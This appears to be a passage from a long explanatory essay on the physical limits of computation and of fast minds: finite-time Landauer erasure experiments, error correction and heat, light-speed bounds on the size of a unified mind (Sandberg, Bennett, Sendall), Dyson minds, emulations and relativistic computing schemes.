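The 1/*τ* rule may fail at very high speeds. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) finds that the extra heat in some one-bit models then rises much more steeply. Quantum effects can also add heat. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes a separate contribution from quantum coherence that is never negative. In *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022) studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single particle. Their results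 suggest that the shortest time in which a system can erase information is ħ/(*k*_B*T*). This is about 2.5 × 10^-14 seconds at room temperature and a hundred times longer at 3 kelvin, so a colder machine would use less energy to erase each bit but could not erase bits as fast.

### What experiments have measured

The clearest recent measurement comes from *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026), which used a mechanical bit. The bit was a microscopic cantilever, like a diving board, that vibrates 1,090 times per second in room-temperature air. A fast feedback loop controlled electric forces that gave the cantilever two resting positions about ten nanometres apart, representing 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the loop merged the two positions and then shifted the cantilever to the chosen side.

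The cantilever needs about two milliseconds to settle. For erasures slower than this, the work needed was about ln 2 + *B*/*τ*, in units of *k*_B*T*, where *τ* is the duration of the erasure and *B* is close to 4 milliseconds. An erasure lasting ten vibrations therefore took about 1.1 *k*_B*T* of work, or 1.6 times the Landauer minimum. Faster erasures by the same method soon became unreliable, with more than a tenth ending in the wrong state.

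The team then used a form of machine learning to find better control sequences, which cut the work of an erasure lasting a single vibration fourfold. When erasures were shorter than the settling time, the work rose more slowly than the slow-erasure rule predicts, because the cantilever had no time to pass its energy to the air and briefly heated up instead. These fast erasures still failed between 0.1% and 1% of the time. That is excellent for a laboratory bit, but a lossless computation of any length would need constant error correction.

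Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, counted individual electrons entering and leaving a silicon cell of this kind at 300 kelvin. Erasing the bit released more heat than the Landauer limit, even when the researchers gave every stage effectively unlimited time. A cell with two stable states could change gradually, but this one has a single state of lowest energy, between its 0 and its 1. The stored charge therefore rushes towards that state as soon as erasure begins, which releases heat however slowly the erasure is carried out. The cell also became less efficient as the researchers made errors rarer.

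*Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements in which real memory cells released more heat the longer an erasure lasted, whereas theory predicts less. Leakage like that in Thornton's formula would produce this pattern. The rule that faster operation releases more heat therefore applies to well-designed devices within a certain range of speeds, and many existing chips are outside that range.

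One experiment appears to erase information with less energy than Landauer's limit requires. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) reports erasures that used 0.54 *k*_B*T*, or 78% of the usual minimum. A deliberate delay in the feedback loop cooled the memory below the temperature of its surroundings, and a colder memory has a lower minimum. The demon in the title is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that reduces entropy by using information about molecules to sort them. Such a demon eventually has to erase its own records, which offsets the reduction.

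### Cold machines and the price of refrigeration

The Landauer minimum is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer lowers it. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied a bit made from a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of electric current in a superconductor, which can sit in either of two positions. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports that flipping the bit takes an estimated five times the Landauer minimum at −269 °C, or about 2 × 10^-22 joules. Amir adds that running the refrigerator considerably reduces the bit's claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips.

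Cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings does not reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, even with a perfect refrigerator. To move heat *Q* from a computer at temperature *T* to surroundings at temperature *T*_env, the refrigerator must release at least *QT*_env/*T* into the surroundings. If *Q* is the Landauer limit for erasing one bit, *k*_B*T* ln 2, this minimum is *k*_B*T*_env ln 2, whatever the computer's temperature. Cooling can still allow superconductivity and reduce errors, but only colder surroundings lower the minimum heat released per erasure.

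Superconducting electronics also show the trade-off between heat and speed. Johnson (2026) lists records for two different kinds of circuit. Adiabatic circuits use the least energy, about 10^-21 joules per operation, which is about 26 times the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin. The fastest circuits run at more than 100 gigahertz.

Reversible chips for room temperature are at an early stage. Vaire tested one called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. That saving is far from the near-zero dissipation that theory allows. The chip combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply whose voltage swings up and down. Outside engineers called the result exciting, but one, Aatmesh Shrivastava, cautioned that adiabatic computing is slow and that the technology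 will take a long time to become mainstream. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the chip's data rate as 500 megahertz and the target for a commercial version as 1 gigahertz.

### Why correcting an error is an erasure

Reversible gates cannot remove errors. A computer might protect a bit by storing it three times, so that 0 becomes 000. If a disturbance flips one copy, the memory holds 100, 010 or 001. Correction must turn all three patterns, as well as an undamaged 000, back into 000, and merging several states into one is an erasure. A reversible machine could instead use spare bits to record which copy flipped, but it would eventually run out of blank bits and have to erase some of its records.

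A long enough lossless computation must therefore release heat even if every gate is reversible. According to Lloyd, a machine that makes *n* errors per second must release at least *nk*_B*T*_env ln 2 watts of heat. For a given error rate per operation, a faster machine makes more errors per second and releases more heat.

The best remedy is to make errors rare. Sandberg treats each stored bit as a particle in an energy valley of depth *E*. The chance that thermal motion knocks the particle out is proportional to e^(−*E*/*k*_B*T*). For a valley as deep as a typical molecular bond, about 10^-19 joules, this factor is around 3 × 10^-11 at room temperature and 10^-21 at half that temperature. A deeper valley does not make a reversible computer dissipate more, since the energy is recoverable. But cooling does not prevent errors caused by cosmic rays or faults in the machine.

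### Lloyd's computer at full speed

Lloyd applied this reasoning to his one-kilogram computer, which at its maximum speed would be a plasma at 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. He assumed that it would shed its errors as thermal radiation at that temperature.

1. A perfectly radiating surface emits σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, is 5.67 × 10^-8. At the laptop's temperature this is 6.7 × 10^27 watts per square metre.
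2. A one-litre cube has six faces with a total area of 0.06 square metres. It can therefore radiate 4.04 × 10^26 watts, about as much as the Sun.
3. Each discarded bit costs at least *k*_B*T* ln 2, which at this temperature is 5.6 × 10^-15 joules. The surface can therefore carry away about 7.2 × 10^40 bits per second.
4. The laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the two gives just over 10^-10 bits per operation.

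At full speed, the computer can therefore make only about one error in 10^10 operations without overheating. Even at that error rate, a power supply would have to replace energy equivalent to the computer's entire mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that such a machine would need to run more slowly than the laws of physics otherwise allow.

The calculation counts only one bit for each error. To correct an error, the machine must also locate it, which at such low error rates takes nearly 40 bits of information per error. Counting these bits would lower the tolerable rate to about 3 errors in 10^12 operations.

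How much slower the machine must run depends on its reliability. With one error per million operations, and one bit per error as Lloyd counts them, the surface would limit it to about 7 × 10^46 operations per second, about 1/7,500 of the maximum. With one error in 10^15 operations, it could run at full speed, though correcting the errors would still release 3 × 10^21 watts. Error correction therefore limits the number of errors per second, so engineers can raise the machine's speed limit by making it more reliable.

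Lloyd also derives a more general version of this limit that does not depend on thermal radiation. A computer cannot expel information faster than it would if all its bits flew outwards at the speed of light. The highest tolerable error rate is then roughly the time a bit takes to flip divided by the time a signal takes to cross the machine. For the one-litre laptop, this again gives about 10^-10.

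### Volume and surface

A solid computer would reach its thermal limit far sooner than Lloyd's plasma. Sandberg imagines a molecular computer with 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre, each switching 10^15 times per second. If every switch erases a bit at room temperature, the machine releases 2.8 × 10^6 watts per cubic centimetre, enough to heat water by nearly 700,000 degrees per second. Sandberg notes that this would vaporise the computer. The assumed density is modest, since he estimates elsewhere that molecules could store about 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre.

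Making the machine larger makes the problem worse. A sphere of radius *r* that releases *P* watts per cubic metre generates (4/3)π*r*³*P* watts, but its surface can radiate only 4π*r*²σ*T*⁴. Doubling the radius multiplies the heat by eight and the surface by four. Setting the two expressions equal gives the largest sphere that stays below a temperature *T*_max:

*r* = 3σ*T*_max⁴/*P*.

If the material can survive 1,000 kelvin, a spherical computer cooled by radiation can have a radius of up to 170 kilometres divided by *P*, the heat it releases in watts per cubic metre. At one watt per cubic metre, it could be the size of a large asteroid. At the power density of Sandberg's molecular computer, the radius would be 60 nanometres, and a sphere that small would contain about a thousandth of a bit. A machine that switched this fast and erased a bit with every switch could not cool itself by radiation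 at any useful size.

A sphere is the worst shape for cooling. Sandberg suggests pumping a coolant through the computer to large external radiators, or spreading the processors out to give them more total surface area. Spreading them out makes signals travel farther, which slows any computation whose parts depend on one another.

Speed makes the size limit stricter. If the heat per step is constant, running a given design twice as fast doubles *P* and halves the largest possible radius. In an adiabatic circuit, where the heat per step also doubles, the largest possible radius falls to a quarter. Reversible computing helps large, slow machines the most and minds run at top speed the least.

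### Dyson's slow thinking

In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked how much subjective time a civilisation could get from a fixed store of energy if speed did not matter. He assumed that the universe would keep expanding and cooling, and that a mind could adjust its pace to its temperature.

If each thought requires a certain number of erasures, its minimum energy is proportional to the temperature *T*. A mind that waits until its surroundings are ten times colder can therefore have ten times as many thoughts with the same energy. Dyson also assumed that the speed of thought is proportional to *T*. By this rule, a mind at 3 kelvin would have a speed-up factor of about 0.01.

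The energy used per second is the number of thoughts per second multiplied by the energy of each, so it falls as *T*². The heat an ordinary surface can radiate falls faster, as *T*⁴, so below a certain temperature a mind that thought continuously would produce more heat than it could lose. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, not thinking again until it had radiated away the heat from its last active period.

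Suppose that such a mind uses half of its remaining energy in each active period and that the temperature also halves from one period to the next. Each period uses half as much energy as the one before, but each thought also takes half as much energy, so every period contains the same number of thoughts. Over an endless series of periods, the mind would have infinitely many thoughts with a finite amount of energy, though at an ever slower pace.

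The main objection comes from the discovery in the late 1990s that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If a cosmological constant is responsible, every observer is surrounded by a horizon that gives off thermal radiation, and the surroundings can never become colder than that radiation, at about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin. Each erasure would then always require at least a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of erasures. Reversible computing could reduce the number of erasures per thought, but a mind that lasted forever would still need erasures to correct its errors.

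The objection rules out infinite subjective time, but the trade-off between speed and energy still holds. Near the minimum temperature, a given store of energy would power about 10^30 times as many thoughts as it does at today's cosmic background temperature of 2.7 kelvin, but by Dyson's rule each subjective second would last about 5 × 10^24 years.

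## How the speed of light ties a mind's speed to its size

Spreading a computer out helps it shed heat but lengthens the paths its signals must travel. The speed of light hardly limits a single small step, since two components an atom's width apart could exchange a signal and a reply more than 10^18 times per second. Components ten centimetres apart could do so at most 1.5 billion times per second, and components on opposite sides of the Earth about 12 times. The speed of light limits how often distant parts of a mind can exchange signals, and this limit matters more as the mind grows or speeds up.

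### The delay ratio

Sandberg measures the problem with a simple ratio:

delay ratio = length of the system / (signal speed × cycle time).

The cycle time is the duration of one basic step, so the ratio is the number of steps a component could complete while a signal crosses the system. For the brain, Sandberg uses a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a cycle time of one millisecond, which gives a ratio of about 1. That signal speed assumes the fastest nerve fibres. At 5 metres per second, a typical speed for long-range connections within the human cortex, the ratio is 20.

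Sandberg put the ratio for a microprocessor in 1999 at between a thousandth and a hundredth, and noted that the problem was growing. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes about a quarter of a clock cycle to cross a two-centimetre chip running at 4 gigahertz, and signals in real wires are slower.

Sandberg gives the internet a ratio of signal delay to cycle time of about 3. That fits a network 1,000 kilometres across with a one-millisecond cycle, the pace of a neuron. Intercontinental messages take hundreds of milliseconds, so their ratio is in the hundreds for a one-millisecond cycle and in the hundreds of millions for a processor with a nanosecond cycle.

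Running a mind faster shortens its cycle and raises its delay ratio in proportion, unless the machine also shrinks or its signals speed up. Light is three million times faster than a signal in the brain's fastest nerve fibres, which travels at 100 metres per second. A brain-sized machine that signals with light could therefore run an emulation three million times faster than the original before its signals took longer, in subjective time, than those in the fastest fibres. This holds whichever theory of consciousness is correct, because it only requires signals to arrive as promptly as they do in the brain.

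### The size rule

A more general rule starts from the integration window, the period within which the parts of a mind must exchange signals to work as one. If the window lasts θ₀ seconds at human speed, then at a speed-up factor of *S* it lasts only θ₀/*S* seconds of outside time. Light must cross the mind within that time, so the mind's length *L* satisfies

*L* ≤ *c*θ₀/*S*.

Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds. He calculates that a human-like mind at normal speed could extend at most 30,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in 100 milliseconds, before delays slowed it down. The table applies the same calculation to faster minds and shorter time windows.

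| Speed-up factor | Distance light travels per subjective second | Largest size, 100-millisecond window | Largest size, 1-millisecond window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 km | 30,000 km | 300 km |
| 1,000 | 300 km | 30 km | 300 m |
| 1 million | 300 m | 30 m | 30 cm |
| 1 billion | 30 cm | 3 cm | 0.3 mm |
| 1 trillion | 0.3 mm | 0.03 mm | 0.0003 mm |

These sizes allow for a signal to cross once. If a reply also has to arrive within the window, they halve.

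The size rule is a special case of the limit from serial depth. The mind needs ten successive exchanges across its full width per subjective second if the window is 100 milliseconds, and a thousand if it is one millisecond. Each exchange takes at least the light-crossing time, however many processors the machine has.

The choice of window therefore changes the possible speedup a hundredfold. A mind 15 centimetres across, about the size of a human brain, could run 200 million times faster than a person with a 100-millisecond window, but only two million times faster with a one-millisecond window. The one-millisecond window is too strict for a mind organised like a human one. A signal at 5 metres per second travels only five millimetres in that time, so even a human brain would not count as one mind. The 100-millisecond window is closer to the timing of the brain-wide responses that accompany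 awareness, which take a few tenths of a second.

The LessWrong essay *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* similarly concludes that the core of a mind running a billion times faster than a human would have to fit inside a desktop computer. It gives the apparent speed of light for such a mind as 300 centimetres per subjective second, which is ten times too high. At the correct speed of 30 centimetres per subjective second, and with a 100-millisecond window, the core would have to be about the size of a walnut.

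The essay also points out that such a small machine is hard to power and cool. At a billion times human speed, the invented mind from earlier sections would release about 3 kilowatts if every operation erased a bit at the room-temperature Landauer limit. A ball three centimetres across would have to shed about 100 watts per square centimetre of surface, roughly 18 times what a surface at 1,000 kelvin can radiate. Even at this theoretical minimum, it would need a pumped coolant.

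### Chord and Arpeggio

The size rule assumes that a mind has an integration window. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2026) examines what that window would have to do. Bennett treats a moment of experience as a set of "ingredients," physical facts such as the firing pattern in one brain region, and distinguishes two postulates about how they combine.

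- Under Arpeggio, each ingredient only has to occur at some point during the window.
- Under Chord, all the ingredients must be present together at some instant, and the places that host them must exchange signals in both directions within the window.

The names come from music, where the notes of a chord sound together and the notes of an arpeggio sound one after another. Suppose seeing a red ball has one ingredient for colour and one for shape. If the colour signal lasts for the first ten milliseconds of a 50-millisecond window and the shape signal for the last ten, the two can form a single experience of a red ball under Arpeggio but not under Chord.

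Chord leads to a maximum size in three steps.

1. Two sites that must communicate can exchange a signal and a reply within the window θ. At least one of the two trips therefore takes no longer than θ/2.
2. If no signal travels faster than *v*, the two sites are at most *v*θ/2 apart.
3. A chain of at most *h* such links joins any two sites in the mind. The mind's diameter *D* is therefore at most *h* × *v*θ/2.

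Writing κ for *h*/2 gives Bennett's bound:

*D* ≤ κ*v*θ.

(*D* here is a diameter, not the serial depth of a program.) If every site communicates with one central hub, any two sites are two links apart and κ is 1. If every site communicates directly with every other, κ is ½. When signals travel at the speed of light, the hub arrangement gives the same sizes as the table above, and the all-to-all arrangement gives sizes half as large.

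The formula restricts a mind's size only if a theory specifies which parts must communicate directly. In a chain of 101 sites where each communicates only with its neighbours, κ is 50, so the bound allows the mind to be 50 times as wide as it would if every site communicated through a central hub. The two ends of a mind that wide could not influence each other within one window, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a moment of experience must be causally connected.

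Bennett illustrates the bound with a 20-millisecond window and signals travelling at 10 metres per second. The largest diameter is then 20 centimetres with a hub and 10 centimetres with all-to-all exchange, so a 15-centimetre human brain would satisfy the bound only if it used something like a hub. With a 50-millisecond window, it would do so either way.

### A model and some primate brains

To see how sharp the limit is, Bennett modeled 10 to 80 sites that sit on a circle and send one another messages. Each message takes the time needed to cover the distance plus a random delay, which averages between zero and 2% of the window. A moment counts as integrated only if every required signal and reply arrives in time.

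The chance of success stays close to 1 while the circle is small and then drops quickly. It reaches one half at a diameter between 0.86 and 1 times *v*θ with a hub, and between 0.41 and 0.5 times *v*θ with all-to-all exchange. Small random delays barely change the threshold. The model defines success as completing these exchanges, so the result is not evidence that minds need them.

Bennett also reanalysed published data on the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, from 15 primates of 14 species. The heaviest brain had 148 times the mass of the lightest, but the longest estimated crossing time for a typical fibre was only 3.4 times the shortest. In four of the animals, this crossing took more than 25 milliseconds one way. Any moment of experience that depends on both hemispheres must last at least as long as a crossing, or about twice as long if a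 signal must also return.

An earlier paper, *Time is of the essence* (1994), estimates that a signal also takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel one way along an average-sized insulated fibre between the temporal lobes of a human brain. A signal and its reply would then take more than 50 milliseconds, which is too long for the 20-millisecond window in Bennett's example but not for a 100-millisecond one. If unity requires exchange between the hemispheres, these measurements set a minimum length for the window, but they do not show that unity requires this exchange.

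Bennett also gives the window an upper limit. If the ingredients must persist long enough to overlap, the window can't be longer than the shortest-lived ingredient. A pattern of activity in the cortex typically lasts 10 to 100 milliseconds. A much longer window requires slower ingredients, and so a different kind of experience. In a ten-metre ant colony, for example, a message moving at about a centimetre per second takes around 17 minutes to cross, by which time any pattern of firing in an ant's brain has long ended. Slower ingredients such as scent trails may last for hours, but Bennett doubts that they could support a unified experience.

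### Why a data centre might fail the test

Distance is not an obstacle for an AI model in a data centre. Bennett notes that its processors can exchange a signal and a reply in microseconds, thousands of times faster than any plausible human-like window requires. Chord is harder to satisfy because it also requires the ingredients to be present at the same instant, and a conventional computer updates only a fraction of a model's values in each clock cycle.

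In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026), Bennett proves that a machine can never have all the contributors to an experience active at the same instant if there are more of them than it can activate at once. The machine can still activate them all in turn within the window, which satisfies Arpeggio. Bennett concludes that under Chord, a strictly sequential computer cannot host an experience that needs two or more simultaneous contributors, however fast it runs. A data centre that activates too few contributors at once would fail for the same reason.

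The theorem is sound, but whether it applies to a data centre depends on what counts as an ingredient. Bennett also shows that Arpeggio and Chord coincide if each ingredient, once it appears, persists until the end of the window. A computer's memory holds values long after the processor has calculated them, so if a stored value can be an ingredient, a machine that computes its values one at a time can still have them all present together at the end. It fails to do so only if an ingredient has to be an active process, which Bennett does not establish.

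Bennett's evidence for Chord comes from brain experiments. In some, a stimulus that people consciously saw produced brief synchrony between distant areas of the cortex, while an unseen one did not, even when local activity was similar. In deep sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain produces a strong response that stays local. Bennett grants that these findings do not prove Chord. They suggest that awareness involves coordination between distant areas, but coordination spread over tens of milliseconds would explain them just as well.

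Chord also implies that two machines could run the same program and behave the same way, yet only one of them might have a unified experience, because their hardware updates its parts in a different order. Many defenders of digital minds would reject this.

### Sendall's round-trip condition

Sendall (2026), in *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, derives a similar condition from relativity. Sendall considers the smallest group of mutually connected parts that a given theory would count as a unified subject, and calls it the kernel. For every pair of parts, one measures how long a signal takes to go out and come back. The longest of these times, Λ, must not exceed the theory's window τ:

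Λ ≤ τ.

The condition covers every pair in the kernel, so a long chain whose members exchange signals only with their neighbours cannot satisfy it. In ordinary flat space, Sendall puts the largest possible kernel at 10^7 to 10^8 metres for windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The exact distances, counting the return trip, are 15,000 to 75,000 kilometres, the same as for Bennett's all-to-all arrangement with signals travelling at the speed of light.

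Sendall's main example is a system falling into a black hole. While it straddles the event horizon, the part inside can receive signals but cannot send any back out. A round trip is never completed, so under a theory that requires two-way exchange, the subject has lost its unity even if every component still works. A network with very long delays fails in the same way, even without a black hole.

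Bennett argues that *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* improves on this condition by including the pattern of connections and replacing the speed of light with the actual signal speed. The second change makes a large difference for brains, whose signals are millions of times slower than light. For an electronic mind, the two conditions give similar answers.

### Whether the window is fixed

Both conditions apply only if a unified mind needs two-way exchange within a window of fixed length. Sendall takes no position on this requirement and presents the result as a constraint on theories that already include it. Bennett defends the requirement but also makes the bound conditional on it.

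Studies of people whose corpus callosum was cut to treat epilepsy suggest that some exchange between the brain's hemispheres matters. According to *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, patients with a complete cut show a profound disruption when a task confines what they see to one hemisphere and their response to the other. One patient, BT, kept a small piece at the back of the corpus callosum and performed about as well as people with an intact one. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that the researchers concluded a small intact section can be enough to integrate the two hemispheres fully.

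A mind may therefore need only a few long-distance connections, which would make a large mind easier to build. But BT's remaining fibres carried signals at ordinary speed, so the case doesn't show how much delay a unified mind can tolerate. The tests also measure how well the hemispheres share information. Sandberg notes that the conscious mind still experiences itself as unitary even after removal of the corpus callosum, so a failure to share information may not divide experience as these theories predict.

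The length of the window is just as uncertain. *The New Tractatus Program* (2026) accepts that a conscious episode needs a window of integration but argues that the window's length depends on the system's architecture. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's causal integration, and *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) explains that the right unit of time in this theory is the one that maximises the rate of integration. The unit can therefore differ between species, and presumably between a brain and a computer.

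If the window can lengthen, light speed sets no maximum size for a mind, but a larger mind must think more slowly. A mind 300,000 kilometres across could have a window of one second instead of a tenth of a second. It would then have a tenth as many successive brain-wide exchanges in the same period. The table above can be read as showing this trade-off between size and speed, which applies to any mind whose thoughts depend on repeated communication between its most distant parts.

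### Fast parts under slower ones

Sandberg points out that people react quickly even though their brains as a whole are slow, because low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own. Slower, higher-level systems regulate them when necessary. People often credit their conscious minds with actions that the lower levels began several hundred milliseconds before they became aware of them. Sandberg conjectures that a mind with more such levels could be far larger than the size rule suggests and still feel unified.

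The evolution of primate brains offers some support. Caminiti, Ghaziri and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution amplified processing with temporally-dispersed, slow, neural connectivity in primates*, found that the expected delay between the hemispheres is twice as long in humans as in macaques. *Time is of the essence* suggests that such delays may push each hemisphere to specialise, because finely timed computations work better within one hemisphere. *Corpus Callosum Size* reports that humans have the smallest corpus callosum of any primate relative to brain size, which may reflect a shift towards smaller local networks. However, *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* cites a large comparison of mammals that found only partial support for the idea that delays drive specialisation.

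A modular machine could combine speeds from different rows of the table. For example, a mind 30 metres across could be made of modules three centimetres wide. With a 100-millisecond window, each module could run a billion times faster than a human, but the whole mind could integrate its results at only a million times human speed. Each module would have 100 subjective seconds to work alone between global exchanges.

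This arrangement speeds up any work that the modules can do separately, but a line of thought in which every step draws on the whole mind still runs at a million times human speed. If subjective time follows the sequence of the mind's unified thoughts, its speed-up factor is a million, and the modules resemble very fast assistants. The more independent the modules are, the less clear it is that they form one mind.

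Sandberg describes an extreme case, a planet-sized computer with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and components that switch in picoseconds. Its delay ratio would be about 4 × 10^10, and only blocks about 0.3 millimetres across would have a ratio of 1. Yet light can cross the planet in 0.06 seconds, so a single mind spread across it could think at roughly human speed. Most of the planet would be wiring. Even if only 1% of the links ran over long distances, they would take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which would form a layer just over a kilometre thick on the surface.

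The alternative to modules is to make the whole machine smaller. Lloyd's one-kilogram black hole is the limiting case, since a signal can cross it in less time than one of its bits takes to flip.

### Minds around stars and black holes

Signal delays become the main limit on a mind's speed at astronomical distances. "Dyson minds" are hypothetical artificial intelligences made of swarms of computers that collect energy around a star or a supermassive black hole. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) report in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* that messages would take about ten minutes to travel between parts of a swarm around a Sun-like star, and could take from days to years around a supermassive black hole.

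The size rule, with one crossing per tenth of a subjective second, implies that a mind spread around a star would need about 100 minutes of outside time for each subjective second, a speed-up factor of about 1/6,000. Light takes 3.3 years to travel one parsec, the distance from a black hole to the surrounding swarm. If each exchange took that long, a subjective second would last 33 years.

Curtis and colleagues suggest that whether a swarm acts as one intelligence or as a loose federation may depend more on such delays than on the available power. A wider swarm can collect more energy and runs cooler than a compact one, but messages take longer to cross it.

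Their proposed solution resembles Sandberg's modules. Local processors would do as much work as possible by themselves, coordinators would manage each ring of the swarm, and a slow global layer would set long-term goals. The mind would have several "rates of cognition" at once. The workshop's report raises the possibility that a coherent mind has no maximum size, provided its architecture adapts to the growing delays. Separate groups of processors could develop their own goals, which would make the swarm more like an ecosystem than a single mind.

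Carrying data physically would not make the slowest layer faster. A spacecraft loaded with storage can deliver more data than a radio link if the load is large enough, about a zettabyte (10^21 bytes) in one of the report's examples. But the spacecraft arrives later than a radio signal would, so it helps with moving archives but not with reaching a joint decision.

### Conversations between fast minds

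Separate minds face the same delays when they talk to each other. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because the delay should be shorter than their reaction time. Light travels 15 kilometres and back in 100 microseconds, which such an emulation experiences as a tenth of a second.

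The distance is inversely proportional to the minds' speed. Minds running a million times faster than humans would have to be within 15 metres of each other, and at a billion times, within 1.5 centimetres. They could still exchange messages over longer distances, but with delays like those of written correspondence. Light takes about 19 milliseconds to travel in a straight line from London to New York. This delay would seem to last 19 seconds to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, about five hours at a million times and seven months at a billion times.

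Hanson expects signal delays to shape where emulations live. Those running at less than 1,000 times human speed could interact fully across a city without moving their hardware, while faster ones would need to be closer together. Since emulations would tend to run at a few standard speeds, cities might divide into districts by speed. Faster emulations could also comfortably control only smaller bodies, about a millimetre tall at 1,000 times human speed.

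The essay *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* predicts that very fast minds would split into isolated cultures. If a message to a distant server takes a fifth of a second today, it would seem to take more than two days to a mind running at a million times human speed. The essay compares this to the world before the telegraph, when new ideas and dialects developed faster than they could spread.

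Several readers of the essay objected that a mind does not have to run at top speed all the time, and that one with long-term goals could wait. Slowing to human speed would indeed let a mind converse at any distance where people can. A mind that normally ran a million times faster than a human could do this for a transatlantic call, but at its normal speed it would have experienced nearly twelve days during each second of the call.

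## Whether relativity could give a computer more time

The limits described so far restrict how many steps a machine can perform per second of its own time. Two ideas seem to get around them. One is a machine whose steps keep getting shorter, so that it finishes infinitely many in a finite time. The other keeps the machine's speed the same but uses relativity so that only a few years pass for the user while the computer runs for centuries.

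### A machine that halves each step

In 1927 the mathematician Hermann Weyl raised the possibility of a machine that performs its first step in half a second and each later step in half the time of the one before. These times add up to one second, so the machine would complete infinitely many steps in that time. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) uses this "Zeno machine" to show that finishing in finitely many steps and finishing in a finite time are separate requirements.

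A Zeno machine could solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No ordinary computer can do this for every program. A Zeno machine could run the program and set a flag if the program stopped. After one second, the flag would be set if the program ever stops and unset if it runs forever. A mind running on such a machine would have infinitely many thoughts in that second.

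Some philosophers have suspected that the idea is contradictory. In 1954 J. F. Thomson imagined switching a lamp on and off at intervals that halve each time, and asked whether it would be on or off at the end. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* finds the same problem in a machine that rewrites one character infinitely often, which leaves its final state undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) reports Paul Benacerraf's reply that Thomson's description is incomplete rather than contradictory, because it covers only the moments before the end. John Earman and John Norton completed it with a ball that bounces on a metal plate at ever shorter intervals. The ball comes to rest on the plate, so the lamp ends up on if contact closes its circuit and off if contact breaks it.

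The decisive objections are physical. Each limit from the earlier sections stops the machine at a particular step.

| Limit | First step that is too short |
|---|---|
| Light crossing a machine ten centimetres wide | 32nd |
| Light crossing an atom | 62nd |
| Floor from the gate-collapse argument (1.8 Planck times) | 143rd |
| Planck time | 144th |
| Quantum speed limit for one gate with a kilogram's entire energy | 169th |

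In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) makes the Planck-time objection and doubts that claims about such machines are relevant to the physical universe. In *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017), the objection is that the energy needed doubles with each step, unless the machine, like Jordan's, avoids reaching a new orthogonal state every time.

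Memory is another obstacle. According to *Is Feasibility in Physics Limited by Fantasy Alone?* (2009), a Zeno machine that uses finite space for every input can compute only what an ordinary computer can. Solving the halting problem would therefore take unlimited memory, which the Bekenstein bound rules out for a machine of finite size and energy.

The machine would also be very slow. It would complete 142 steps before reaching the gate-collapse floor, where physics stops it. A 4-gigahertz processor completes 142 clock cycles in 36 nanoseconds.

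### A user who ages less than the computer

Aaronson describes the simplest relativistic scheme, in which a user starts a computer on a hard problem, travels by spaceship at nearly the speed of light and comes back for the answer. The scheme relies on the twin paradox of special relativity, in which a twin who flies away and returns ages less than the twin who stays at home. The user therefore has to travel while the computer stays behind, so that more time passes for the computer.

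Borsten and Kim define the time advantage α as the time that passes on the computer's clock divided by the time that passes on the user's. If the user travels at a constant speed *v*, α is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), ignoring the time spent speeding up and turning round. An advantage of 1,000 requires 99.99995% of the speed of light. A 70-kilogram user would then have a kinetic energy of 6 × 10^21 joules, 999 times the energy equivalent of their mass.

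For a user who accelerates steadily, Borsten and Kim's formula can be written as

α = 2 sinh(*aτ*/2*c*) / (*aτ*/*c*),

where *a* is the acceleration the user feels and *τ* is the time on the user's clock. The function sinh *x* is close to *x* when *x* is small and grows exponentially when *x* is large.

Suppose the user accelerates at 9.81 metres per second squared, which feels like standing on Earth. After one year on the user's clock, *aτ*/*c* is 1.03 and α is 1.045, so the computer has gained about 16 days. After ten years, *aτ*/*c* is 10.3 and α is about 17, so the computer has worked for 169 years.

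In this calculation, the clocks start as the user passes the computer at high speed, with the engine pushing the user back towards it. The user slows to a stop, then speeds up in the other direction until they pass the computer again. On the ten-year journey, both passes happen at 99.993% of the speed of light. A user who starts and ends at rest beside the computer has to speed up and brake on each leg, and needs twice as long for the same advantage.

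| Time on the user's clock | α, passing the computer at speed | α, starting and ending at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.045 | 1.01 |
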